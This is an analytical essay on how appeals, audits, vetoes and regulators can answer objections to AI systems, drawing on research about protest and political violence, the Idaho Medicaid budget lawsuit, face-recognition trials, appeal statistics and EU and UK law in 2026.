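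Kern (2017), in *The Effect of Direct Democratic Participation on Citizens' Political Attitudes in Switzerland*, repeated the earlier analysis and got the same result. She then replaced trust in cantonal authorities with a broader measure that included trust in parliament, the courts, the police and the political parties. With both factors in the model, neither the extent of the rights nor their use made a detectable difference to this broader trust. But where rights were extensive, people felt they had more influence over government, regardless of how often they voted. This resembles the student experiment, in which having the opportunity to speak mattered but speaking did not. This finding is mildly encouraging for an appeals process that few people will ever use. For a process in constant use, the findings suggest that people may come to distrust the body they keep having to correct without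 losing faith in the rest of the system.

A route can also work when the challenge formally fails. Fatke (2014), in *The Political Sociology of Direct Democracy*, describes a campaign in Basel in 1845 against a law that restricted the carrying of arms. Opponents could veto a law only if a large share of the electorate, originally two-thirds, objected in writing. This procedure mobilised people while giving them a formal way to object. Newspapers, gun associations and opposition politicians rallied people to sign, and 46.5% of eligible voters did. The veto failed, but the government dropped the law anyway.

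### Riots in American cities

Researchers have disagreed about whether local politics helps explain riots. Stanley Lieberson and Arnold Silverman found that race riots were more likely where voters had a less direct link to their council members. Separate studies by Bryan Downes and Seymour Spilerman found that little mattered except the number of Black residents.

Lieske's 1978 paper *The Conditions of Racial Violence in American Cities* applied Eisinger's framework to 334 racial disorders in 119 cities between 1967 and 1969. Its definition of a disorder covered anything from four people taunting officials to days of arson and looting. Lieske adjusted for the size of the nonwhite population, since more people means more chances for a riot to start.

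This study comes close to testing an appeals route. In a survey of riot cities, Black residents had named police practices as their chief grievance, and some cities had set up boards to hear complaints against officers. Cities with such boards were no more or less likely to have riots than those without, and the same was true of cities where citizens had the power to investigate. But Lieske recorded only whether the board and the power existed, so a board that had never disciplined anyone counted the same as one that regularly did. Some cities may also have created their boards because they already had trouble.

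The results for other kinds of access were mixed. Riots were more likely where Black families were less poor and schools less segregated, but also where Black unemployment was relatively high and schools had few Black teachers for the number of Black pupils. Lieske concluded, like Eisinger, that unrest was most likely in cities that were partly open and partly closed. By including measures of closed institutions, he could explain 43% of the variation, up from 32%.

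He then fitted a curve in which rioting rises at first and then falls as Black residents' education, jobs and incomes improve. The evidence for the fall comes from very few cities, with only six in the most prosperous group. Most of the other relationships he found disappear when he looks at the South or the North alone. Lieske argues that region isn't a competing explanation, because the conditions he studied are what made northern cities different from southern ones. He may be right, but then his study of 119 cities is close to a single comparison between two regions that differed in many ways he didn't measure.

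### Nuclear power in four democracies

Kitschelt (1986), in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, extended the idea from cities to countries. He asked why movements against nuclear power behaved so differently in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He classified each country by whether outsiders could get their demands into the political system and whether the government could carry out its decisions. Sweden and the United States were open to outsiders' demands, while France and West Germany were closed. Sweden and France were good at carrying out their policies, and the United States and West Germany were weaker.

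In the open countries, opponents mostly lobbied, took part in hearings, sued or worked through political parties. In the closed ones, they were more likely to confront the state directly. In July 1977, a police grenade killed a demonstrator, Vital Michalon, during a march on the reactor site at Creys-Malville in France. A few months earlier, police had arrested more than 1,400 people who occupied the Seabrook site in New Hampshire as an act of civil disobedience and did not fight back.

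A comparison of four countries can't establish much, since they differ in many other ways. Kitschelt notes that student movements in the late 1960s had also been more militant in France and West Germany, and that the anti-nuclear groups recruited some of their members from those movements. This could mean that closed systems keep producing militants or, equally, that militants carried their habits from one cause to the next. In *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles* (1990), the sociologist Dieter Rucht compared three of the same countries and judged the concept of political opportunity too simple to explain the variety of groups and tactics he found. According to Meyer, the few studies that have tested political opportunity against other explanations have produced mixed results.

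Kitschelt's "openness" refers to access to the political process, which objectors can have without ever winning. He points out that by 1986 no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had permanently revoked a licence to build or run a nuclear plant. Yet most American opponents remained peaceful, perhaps because they had a chance of delaying a plant, or perhaps for reasons other than the prospect of winning. Mass protest did not reliably succeed either. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a later comparative study, concludes that neither critical public opinion nor sizeable protest is sufficient to change nuclear policy.

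### Democracy and civil war

The same curve appears in research on civil war. In *Toward a Democratic Civil Peace?* (2001), Håvard Hegre, Tanja Ellingsen, Scott Gates and Nils Petter Gleditsch studied the years from 1816 to 1992 and found that countries between dictatorship and democracy had the highest risk of civil war, even when they had had time to settle down after a change of regime. The usual explanation, which resembles Eisinger's, is that harsh dictatorships crush rebels before they can organise and democracies give them a better way to get what they want, while the regimes in between do neither well.

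James Vreeland found a flaw in how Hegre and his colleagues measured regime type. They used the Polity index, which scores countries from full autocracy to full democracy by adding up several components. Two of these describe how people take part in politics, and their coding rules refer to political violence. If rival factions are fighting, coders can assign a middling value on these components, so a civil war can itself push a country towards the middle of the scale. In *The Effect of Political Regime on Civil War* (2008), Vreeland rebuilt the index without the two components, and the inverted U disappeared.

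Zachary Jones and Yonatan Lupu, in *Is There More Violence in the Middle?* (2018), used a statistical method that doesn't assume the shape of the relationship. They found the most consistent support for the inverted U in smaller civil conflicts and none in government repression. Part of the original finding, though perhaps not all of it, was therefore probably an artefact of the index.

Vreeland's objection applies well beyond civil war. If a researcher classifies counties as closed to objections because their hearings on data centres ended in shouting and arrests, then her finding that closed counties have more unrest is circular, because she used unrest to define closure. She needs to measure closure with information recorded before the unrest began, such as who had standing, how many decisions officials had reversed, or whether they had signed the contract before the hearing.

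Research on civil war is also only indirect evidence about complaints processes. Polity scores measure how a country chooses its rulers and limits their power, and two countries with the same score may treat a benefits claimant very differently.

### A randomised trial in Liberia

The studies described so far compare places that already differed, so they cannot show that differences in access caused the differences in unrest. Christopher Blattman, Alexandra Hartman and Robert Blair ran an experiment in rural Liberia, where people often fight over land and the courts are weak. They randomly chose 86 of 246 towns to receive a mass education campaign that taught residents to negotiate and mediate disputes and promoted the norm of settling them without violence. About 15% of adults in those towns took part.

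*How to Promote Order and Property Rights under Weak Rule of Law?* (2014) reported the first results. A year after the campaign, trained towns had resolved more of their land disputes and had less violence than the others. People who had not taken part also benefited. But residents of trained towns punished one another outside the law more often, and there was weaker evidence that they had more nonviolent disagreements. Any increase in disagreements may be harmless, or even a sign that people had begun to raise complaints they used to keep to themselves. The increase in extrajudicial punishment is harder to excuse, because getting better at acting together can also help a town punish someone it has decided is guilty.

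*Engineering Informal Institutions* (2021) reports the team's follow-up three years later. Violent disputes were still much rarer in the trained towns. Residents with political connections felt more secure in their property, but those with few connections felt less secure. Counting only violent incidents can therefore miss losses among people who are too weak to fight.

This is the strongest evidence here that better ways of handling disputes can reduce attacks on people, but the disputes were between neighbours, and either side could offer a compromise, such as moving a boundary. Appeals and local vetoes are different, since a claimant whose benefits an algorithm has stopped, for example, can't bargain with the agency on equal terms. The results also depend on what people told interviewers, and residents who had just been taught that violence was wrong may have been less willing to report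 it.

Graeme Blair, Jeremy Weinstein, Fotini Christia and colleagues (2021) later tested something closer to a complaint to an authority, in coordinated trials of community policing in six countries in Latin America, Africa and Asia. Police held meetings with residents, patrolled on foot and took up local problems. The programme did not increase trust in the police or reduce crime. The researchers thought that senior officers had not kept supporting the programme, that police forces rotated officers too often, and that police lacked the resources to act on the problems residents raised.

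### Police, rivals and small armed groups

Donatella della Porta, an Italian sociologist, used the life histories of militants to study why, among thousands of people with the same grievance, a dozen start killing. Comparisons of cities or towns can't explain this. *Social Movements, Political Violence, and the State* (1995) compares left-wing movements in Italy and West Germany from the 1960s onwards. *Clandestine Political Violence* (2013) adds the Italian far right, Basque nationalists and Islamist groups.

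She describes a sequence in which most steps involve lawful protest or disorder. People march, and police respond with force that protesters consider unjust. Some protesters bring helmets and then weapons, at first to defend themselves. Rival groups clash with them, and factions within the same movement compete to look the most committed. As the larger movement declines, the most militant networks, often made up of close friends, become isolated. Going underground then cuts them off from anyone who might disagree. They need money and hiding places, so they spend more and more of their effort on keeping the group going.

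On 2 June 1967, for example, a West Berlin police officer shot dead a student, Benno Ohnesorg, at a protest against a visit by the Shah of Iran. A court later acquitted the officer. Many young Germans took both events as proof that the state would neither listen to them nor hold itself to account, and one armed group named itself after the date of the shooting.

Closure plays a part in this account, but it is a different kind from the closure in Eisinger's theory. Police violence, and courts that then excused it, often radicalised people, and no hearing on the original issue would have undone that. So a well-designed appeals process could coexist with policing that turns people who lose their appeals into militants. In a dispute over a data centre, how police treat protesters at the gate may matter as much as what the planning board decides.

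Della Porta interviewed people who had become violent. Thousands of others marched beside them and had friends whom police had beaten, without becoming violent themselves. Her interviews can therefore show how radicalisation happened but not how likely it was. Her account also relies on friendships and rivalries, so it doesn't fit someone who acts alone.

*Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (2022), by Anselm Hager and Krzysztof Krakowski, uses secret police files from communist Poland to examine protest and sabotage separately. Communities with more secret police officers organised more protests but committed less sabotage. The researchers argue that surveillance angered people and gave them a reason to show openly whose side they were on, and that protesters avoided sabotage so that bystanders and officials would recognise their motives as political.

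### Does violence pay?

Two studies of American politics reach opposite conclusions about whether disorder helps a cause.

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) studied Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests voted 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points more Democratic in presidential elections. Nonviolent protests won sympathetic news coverage especially when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. When protesters began the violence, newspapers and politicians talked about controlling crime and disorder instead. To estimate the effect of riots in 1968, Wasow used rainfall, reasoning that rain keeps crowds at home but is otherwise unrelated to how people vote. He estimated that violent protest moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points, probably enough to give Richard Nixon the presidency.

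Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) studied the 1992 Los Angeles riot, which began after a jury acquitted police officers who had beaten Rodney King, a Black motorist. More than fifty people died. The researchers compared support for public school spending in a California election a few weeks later with support two years earlier, and found that it had risen markedly near the riot. They attribute the rise mainly to Black and white residents whom the riot motivated to vote, and they found that the increase in participation lasted more than a decade.

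The two results can both be true. The Los Angeles voters who responded lived near the riot, in a liberal city, and were deciding on local spending. The 1968 election was national, and most voters saw the riots on television. Disorder might help a movement win over a city council but hurt it in a national election. If so, it would be more tempting in a dispute over a single site, where a few local officials decide, than in a campaign to regulate AI nationally.

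Both estimates can be challenged. Jonathan Mellon has listed nearly 200 other things that researchers have linked to the weather, any of which might undermine studies like Wasow's that rely on rain. Enos and his colleagues studied only one riot, and they can't rule out that something else changed in the same neighbourhoods between the two elections.

Violence may also help moderates in the same movement who had no part in it. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), using two online experiments with a total of 2,772 participants. When people read that one faction of a movement used radical tactics, such as violence or destroying property, they gave more support to the moderate faction, which seemed more reasonable by comparison. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

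If that holds outside the laboratory, moderates who condemn an attack may still benefit from it, and an authority that invites them to talks right afterwards could unintentionally reward the attackers. But the participants read descriptions that clearly separated the factions, and a company that uses a real attack to discredit all its opponents will make the factions harder to tell apart.

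## Matching the objection to a route

The same institution can be open to one objection and closed to another, although political scientists usually classify a whole city or country as open or closed. A benefits agency with an honest appeals tribunal is open to a claimant who thinks her payment is wrong but closed to her neighbour, who thinks software shouldn't decide anyone's payment. Anyone designing a route therefore needs to find out what each objector wants changed and who has the power to change it.

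### What people contest

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 disputes over AI. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", and added cases from two earlier academic studies and the news, which gave them 87 candidates. They kept a case only if identifiable people had made a specific demand of an identifiable company or authority, which ruled out manifestos and general online argument. They stopped adding cases when new ones no longer added new kinds of objection or response. One researcher coded every case and two others each checked half. The coders disagreed about 12 cases, mostly because the first had missed some evidence.

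The study distinguishes objections to a system's output, its design, the infrastructure it runs on, its context of use and institutional practice. An objection to output could concern a decision like one in Arkansas, where an algorithm cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems", according to The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026). An objection to design could concern a model such as the Dutch one for childcare benefits that treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. People who oppose face recognition in public places however well it works are objecting to the context of use. Objections to institutional practice concern how an organisation buys, runs and oversees a system, including whether it keeps the system secret or excludes the people affected.

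In the study's coding, 15 of the 43 disputes involved outputs, but only three were about outputs alone. Thirty involved institutional practice and one involved infrastructure. Individual appeals alone could have met the whole objection in three cases at most. Many disputes began with one bad decision and widened as people learned how the organisation had made it.

These proportions don't hold for AI disputes in general. Pi and colleagues relied on public sources, which they acknowledge favour high-profile cases. A claimant who phoned once to complain and then gave up would not be in the sample. They also excluded people who quietly evade or subvert a system, so the study can't show how often challenges succeed or whether anyone who lost turned to sabotage.

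### How institutions push back

Most of the organisations in the study resisted, in six ways. Some denied responsibility. Workday, whose software screens job applicants, argued that employers made the hiring decisions, and Air Canada described its chatbot as a separate legal entity. Some denied or played down the harm. An executive of an American eating disorders charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot, but the charity later withdrew the chatbot. Some tried to restrict the avenues for a challenge. Arkansas argued that patients had to exhaust its internal procedures before they could sue.

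Other organisations defended the algorithm by praising its objectivity or blaming the staff who used it. Detroit's police chief blamed "poor investigative work" for the arrest of a pregnant woman after a false face match. Organisations also withheld information, citing trade secrets or, in data centre disputes, non-disclosure agreements. Finally, they made small concessions and delayed larger ones. When the French data protection authority fined Amazon €32 million for monitoring warehouse workers, the company appealed and continued the practice.

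Some of these defences may be true. Workday doesn't hire anyone, and officers can misuse a good tool. But because institutions raise them regularly, a route's rules should settle in advance who may bring a complaint, who must answer it and which documents the complainant can see.

Pi and colleagues identify five factors that shaped the outcomes. Challenges did better when:

- the harm was concrete and traceable to somebody's decision;
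- the challengers had allies and publicity;
- giving way was cheap, usually because an alternative was ready;
- some authority could enforce the result;
- the challengers presented single incidents as part of a wider pattern.

The Stanford vaccine dispute of December 2020 combined several of these. An algorithm left frontline hospital staff out of the first wave of Covid-19 vaccinations, doctors in training protested, and within days the hospital went back to allocating doses by human judgement.

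Strength in one factor did not make up for the lack of another. European regulators fined Clearview AI, an American company that sells face searches built on photographs taken from the web, €95.7 million between 2022 and 2024. The violations were well documented and the campaigners well organised, but Clearview has paid almost nothing because it has no office or assets in the European Union that regulators could reach. The researchers drew the factors from cases whose results they already knew, so nobody has yet shown that the factors predict how a new dispute will end.

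### Fourteen years in Idaho

The study's main example of a long dispute is *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a lawsuit about Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Idaho's programme lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home with paid support instead of in an institution. Each year an assessor scores a person's needs and software turns the scores into a budget. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) shows the calculation for one plaintiff. The software started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, and then adjusted for her other needs.

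Around 2011 some budgets fell steeply, one man's from about $52,000 to $34,000. In *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink*, Eppink (2023) recalls writing to the state as the participants' lawyer to ask how it had calculated the cuts. Its attorneys replied that the system was a "trade secret". He sued in January 2012, and within weeks the court ordered the state to disclose the system, which was a set of formulas in an Excel spreadsheet.

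Participants already had a formal route, but it was poorly matched to the problem. Staff had once been able to reconsider the software's figure, and they raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed, but the state abolished that step. That left an informal review by a manager, who could raise a budget only to protect "health and safety", a phrase that no rule defined, and who gave no reasons for refusing. Participants could then go to a hearing officer, who could send a case back but could not change a budget. The state also barred them from using the assessor's scoring booklet at the hearing, so they had no way to prove a scoring error. Nearly 39% of participants had no legal guardian to help them. A coordinator who worked with participants testified that most of her clients could not read the notice telling them about the cut.

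No appeal could have repaired the formula, which the state had built from 733 usable records out of an original 3,512. State officials estimated that it gave 10% to 15% of participants too little, but they had never checked. In March 2016 the judge ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits, violating their constitutional right to due process. He also ordered the state to define "health and safety", explain its refusals and ensure that every participant had a suitable representative before confirming a cut.

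Pi and colleagues attribute this success to a change of argument. They write that the plaintiffs turned to procedural rights when secrecy blocked scrutiny of the formula, and they recommend that tactic to others. The court record supports only part of this account. The plaintiffs had the formulas early on, and their case against the tool depended on technical evidence about its data. Eppink says the lawsuit took more than $40,000 for experts and over 2,000 hours of legal work, and concludes that class actions by poor families are no way to govern AI.

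The plaintiffs' win did not produce a new tool. Under a settlement the court approved in January 2017, the state aimed to replace the old tool within about two years, but it missed that goal and then a court deadline of June 2022. It had chosen a replacement whose publisher would not let participants see the manual. In 2023 a magistrate judge held that withholding the manual "defies logic", according to the ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group that represents the plaintiffs. The publisher then pulled out.

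The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) found the state in contempt, though the judge called the question close. The state blamed conditions attached to federal pandemic funding. The judge accepted that it had made serious efforts but found that it had postponed the launch on its own authority instead of asking him for more time. He added that federal courts "aren't at their best" when supervising settlements meant to reform whole departments. In January 2026 the state's health department described itself as "back to square one" in the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026), which also suggested withdrawing money that legislators had set aside for the settlement. Pi and colleagues code the tool as abandoned, but the state was still using it in March 2025.

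The quickest remedy was temporary. Early in the case the court restored the plaintiffs' budgets to their pre-July 2011 levels, and it later extended that protection to everyone in the programme, about 3,600 people. Under the settlement, they could keep an older budget if it was higher while they waited for the new tool. Designers should provide for this kind of freeze from the start, because someone who depends on round-the-clock care can't wait years for a better formula.

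### From the objection to the route

People seldom state their objection in the terms a formal route requires, so asking a few questions before choosing a procedure can help. Would you still object if the system never made a mistake? If so, the objection is to the use itself, and an appeal will not resolve it. Would you object if the data centre were in another county? If not, the objection is to the site. Would you object if people did the same job without AI? If so, the objection is to the policy, and changing the software won't resolve it. The answers may be mixed, and an opponent who has hired a lawyer may give whichever answers help their case under the rules.

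| Objection | Route | Body with power over it | When it must open | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This decision about me is wrong" | Appeal | Tribunal or official who can replace the decision | Before the decision takes effect | Corrected decision, back payment |
| "It makes the same mistake about many people" | Audit or group lawsuit | Regulator or court that can order changes | Before launch and after each revision | Repair, withdrawal, review of past decisions |
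| "My employer shouldn't use it this way" | Bargaining | Employer, or an arbitrator who can bind it | Before the employer signs with the vendor | Limits on use, human approval |
| "Nobody should use AI for this here" | Local vote or veto | Council or legislature that controls the purchase | Before purchase and at each renewal | Refusal, narrower purpose, end date |
| "They hid it and nobody checks it" | Audit or lawsuit | Regulator, court or elected overseer | While officials are writing the rules | Disclosure, human review, new oversight |
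| "Don't build it here" | Local veto | Planning authority | Before land, power or tax deals bind anyone | Refusal, smaller site, noise and water limits |
| "Nobody should build AI this powerful" | No local route | National regulator or treaty body | Before training or release | Refused or conditional licence |

Identifying who has the power to act on an objection can be harder than identifying the objection. Balayn, Pi and colleagues (2024), in *From Stem to Stern*, note that many companies may contribute to one system, so it's unclear who must answer for the result. Contracts can also remove the power to grant a remedy. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees petitioned against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it when it expired the following year. But Google and Amazon's 2021 Project Nimbus contract with the Israeli government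 bars the companies from cutting off service because of a boycott. Google could give every employee who objects to Nimbus a full hearing and still be unable to do what they ask without breaking the contract, so employees needed a route for objecting before Google signed.

The people who run a route should also be able to refer cases elsewhere. If a tribunal sees the same error in fifty appeals, it needs a way to refer the AI system to a regulator. Otherwise, each claimant will have to discover the fault alone.

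### The passenger who matched nobody

British Transport Police worked with bodies including Network Rail and the Department for Transport to plan a six-month trial of live face recognition, which began at London Bridge station on 11 February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *British Transport Police trial live facial recognition at London Bridge station* (2026). Cameras compare passing faces with a watchlist, and an officer reviews each suggested match before deciding whether to intervene, according to City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests*. In August the police and Transport for London were running another trial on the Underground, starting at Victoria. The system immediately deletes the data of people who match nobody on the watchlist, according to the OECD's *Live Facial Recognition Trial Raises Privacy Concerns at London Tube Stations* (2026).

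Suppose the cameras scan 50,000 people in a day and produce 20 alerts, five of them false. If the police create a right to correct a false match and it works perfectly, it helps five people. A commuter who objects to having her face scanned on the way to work is one of the 49,980 who matched nobody. She has no error to correct and, because the system has deleted her data, no record to bring to a hearing. Deletion protects her privacy but doesn't answer her objection. If the corrections make the system more accurate, the police will have a better argument for keeping it.

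Her objection resembles that of Big Brother Watch (2026), a British civil liberties group, which opposes subjecting "law-abiding passengers" to mass biometric surveillance and complains that police forces write their own rules. When the Underground trial began, the group also attacked the technology as error-ridden, a separate complaint that better software could weaken. A route that met the objection to scanning would have to let someone outside the police refuse the cameras before they go live, and decide again when a trial ends.

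Signs and published policies don't give people that power. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga argue in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) that transparency about public-sector AI often gives people information they can't act on. A sign at the ticket barrier could at least let the commuter choose another route, if she has one.

Even a well-matched route can fail on legal grounds. In 2022 consumer groups in São Paulo sued to stop face recognition on the metro, and a judge suspended the system. That October a higher court let it resume because Brazil's data protection law exempts public security.

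### Objections without a competent forum

Two of the 43 cases concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. One is the 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, whose signatories asked laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months, and the other is a hunger strike against Anthropic, an AI company. Neither got more than a symbolic response. Pi and colleagues say the letter failed because the harm had not yet happened and the demand threatened the commercial direction of a whole industry. For such cases they suggest gathering evidence first, for instance through coordinated freedom of information requests. These requests work better against government departments than against private laboratories, which freedom of information laws generally don't cover.

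A council can refuse a data centre, but the company can train its model elsewhere. Opponents of frontier AI may still fight local projects, hoping that enough refusals will slow the industry down. This is lawful and gives them some leverage. But the council has to decide about land, water and noise, and a refusal based on the risk of human extinction could be vulnerable in court. A chair who invites hours of testimony about extinction and then rules it irrelevant risks angering the people who testified. It would be more honest to say at the start what the council can't decide, and to forward those objections to a legislature.

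A national legislature can already restrict frontier AI, and it could authorize a regulator to license the training or release of the most capable models. For this to give objectors a formal route, the regulator would have to hear them as well as applicants, publish its reasons and answer to a court if it ignored the evidence. An objector might then win a delay, a safety condition or a refusal. American opponents of nuclear power had roughly this kind of access and mostly stayed peaceful.

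A national regulator could not stop a laboratory abroad, and Clearview's unpaid fines suggest that penalties achieve little against a company with no assets to seize. Stopping development everywhere would take a treaty and a body to enforce it. That body would probably hear complaints from governments rather than individuals, so an objector would first have to persuade her own government.

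## Appeals against individual AI decisions

Appeals suit the narrowest objection to an AI deployment, that a decision about one person is wrong. Suppose a woman's housing benefit stops because software matched her record to someone else's wages. To get it back, she has to find out that software was involved and what it got wrong, file in time, and reach someone who can overrule the decision before she loses her flat. An agency can make any of these steps nearly impossible without abolishing the right to appeal.

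### From notice to remedy

A notice of AI use in the refusal letter reaches people when they need it, and it can name the tool, the deadline and the place to appeal. A notice on the application form reaches every claimant, but few will remember it months later. Agencies should also disclose software that only advises, since an official who copies its score into a letter may believe he decided the case himself.

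The letter then has to give reasons. The agency can describe how the model works in general, list the data it used about this claimant, or say what would have changed the result. To correct an error, the claimant mostly needs the data. If she reads "We recorded wages of £1,400 from a warehouse in March", she can reply that she has never worked in a warehouse, which she couldn't do from a diagram of the model. Agencies that look for fraud worry, with some reason, that full explanations teach people how to cheat. They can give the claimant her own data and show the rest to the reviewer.

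Fees, short time limits and online-only forms keep people from appealing, and so does losing income while they wait for a decision. An agency can prevent that loss by continuing to pay until the appeal is decided, but it will then pay some people who weren't entitled to the money, and may never recover it. An agency can also send some refusals to a reviewer automatically, so that the people refused don't have to appeal. Idaho's staff once did something like this with disability budgets and raised most of the ones they reviewed.

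An appeal may go to a reviewer in the same office, in another department or on an outside tribunal. Separation from the original decision-makers helps, but the reviewer also needs the power to overrule the software's output, access to evidence the software never had, and enough time. Someone who clears 200 files in an eight-hour day spends an average of 2.4 minutes on each. Reviewers also tend to defer to a score they have already seen, so an agency might have them judge the file before they see the score.

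A deadline matters only if the agency is penalized for missing it. The simplest penalty is that the claimant wins by default. The agency should then put her in the position she would have been in without the mistake, by paying what she is owed and correcting her record, including in any database that copied the mistake. Restoring the benefit doesn't repair the damage if she has lost her flat in the meantime.

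After a successful appeal, someone should record why the decision was wrong and check other people's files for the same fault. Many agencies have no reason to do this, because nobody is waiting for the results.

### What the reversal rate hides

Suppose an agency uses a model to refuse 100,000 claims, and 5,000 of the refusals are wrong. A tenth of the wrongly refused people appeal, and 400 of those 500 win. Another 950 people appeal correct refusals and lose. The agency has then reversed 28% of the 1,450 appealed refusals, but 4,600 of the 5,000 errors, or 92%, still stand.

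Small changes in who appeals can move the reversal rate a long way without telling anyone how many errors remain:

| Situation | Appeals | Won | Reversal rate | Errors still standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,450 | 400 | 28% | 4,600 |
| Twice as many rightly refused people appeal | 2,400 | 400 | 17% | 4,600 |
| Half of the wrongly refused people appeal | 3,450 | 2,000 | 58% | 3,000 |
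| Original example, and the agency fixes one shared fault | 1,450 | 400 | 28% | 1,840 |

In the last row, 60% of the successful appeals came from one data-matching fault. If that fault also caused 60% of all the errors, it produced 3,000 wrong refusals, and appeals have already corrected 240. If the agency finds and corrects the other 2,760, it will fix nearly seven times as many errors as all the successful appeals did, but its reversal rate won't change.

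Only 5% of refusals are wrong, but a critic could use the 28% to suggest that more than a quarter are. Because appeals catch just 8% of the mistakes, the agency could also mislead people by using the 28% to suggest that its appeals process catches them. To learn the error rate, the agency would have to review refusals that nobody appealed. A random sample of 400 would contain about 18 errors, enough for a rough estimate.

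KFF, an American health research organisation, found that insurers running private Medicare plans turned down 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of those refusals, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 81.7% of the ones appealed. More than 90% of all the refusals therefore stood. Nobody knows how many of those were wrong, and people who appeal probably have better cases than people who don't. Software did not make all of these decisions.

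The same arithmetic bears on whether appeals prevent violence and sabotage. In the original example, the frustration effect might anger the 1,050 people who were heard and lost, 100 of whom were right. Another 4,500 wrongly refused people never reached a reviewer, so they don't appear in the agency's appeal files. If closure drives people to sabotage, these are the people to worry about.

### The law in December 2026

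Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) says organisations may make such decisions when a contract requires it, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Where a law authorises the automation, as it might for a benefits agency, the legislature chooses the safeguards. An organisation has a month to answer a request under Article 22 and can take two more if the case is complex.

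Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which tempts organisations to add a human who approves everything. European regulators closed that gap on paper in 2017 by requiring meaningful human involvement, "not a token review". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit bureau's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it, so the bureau can't avoid responsibility by pointing to the lender. In February 2025 the court ruled that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that claims a trade secret must submit the claim to a regulator or a court, as Rijo notes, and can't refuse to answer. Idaho's attorneys had refused on trade-secret grounds when a lawyer asked how the state had cut disability budgets.

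The EU is revising the GDPR but has not yet changed Article 22, the right not to be subject to purely automated decisions. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but talks can't start until the European Parliament has one too (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament's position in February. A draft that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in May kept the right. It also included a non-binding recital, meant to guide interpretation, that allowed organisations to automate a decision even if a human could have made it. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, wanted that permission in the binding text and regards the draft as a retreat.

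Enforcement can be slow and lead to large fines. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically suspending drivers when its systems suspected fraud or customers rated them badly, and for not telling them enough about it. Some drivers lost their accounts permanently. The case covered 2018 to 2022, and Uber has stopped the practice and appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The fine is the second largest under European privacy law, as Gore-Langton reports in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026). It does not compensate drivers for lost income, so those who want compensation have to sue.

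**The United Kingdom.** On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in British law, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone on most legal grounds, though tighter limits remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Since June 2026 they have also had to run a complaints procedure for data protection and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. The British rule mostly permits automated decisions and relies on people to object afterwards, whereas the EU prohibits them by default. If only a tenth of wrongly refused people object, the British approach leaves more errors in place than the EU's unless organisations look for them.

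Under Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, anyone who has grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but it need not correct the decision that prompted it. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part AI played in a decision that they think harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, but no right to have the decision changed. It applies to most of the "high-risk" uses in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, education and access to essential services.

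Both articles have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which revised the Act's timetable in July, left them unchanged but postponed two related rules to 2 December 2027: the criteria for calling an Annex III system high-risk, and the duty to tell people that such a system is helping to decide about them. For those sixteen months, a person may have a right to an explanation under the Act, but nobody has a duty under the Act to tell her that the system was used. A company could also argue that it has no high-risk system until the criteria apply, and the amended text doesn't settle whether that is correct.

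The Act's high-risk rules do not cover systems already in use when the rules take effect, unless somebody significantly changes their design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they are unchanged, but private companies have no deadline for unchanged systems. In the summer of 2026, several member states had not yet appointed the authorities that would receive complaints under Article 85, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

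The EU's most complete appeals route, in the Digital Services Act, covers social media posts. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give reasons and disclose any automation. Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and qualified staff must supervise the response. Under Article 21, the user can then go to an independent dispute body, which charges users little or nothing and normally has 90 days to decide. Its decision doesn't bind the platform.

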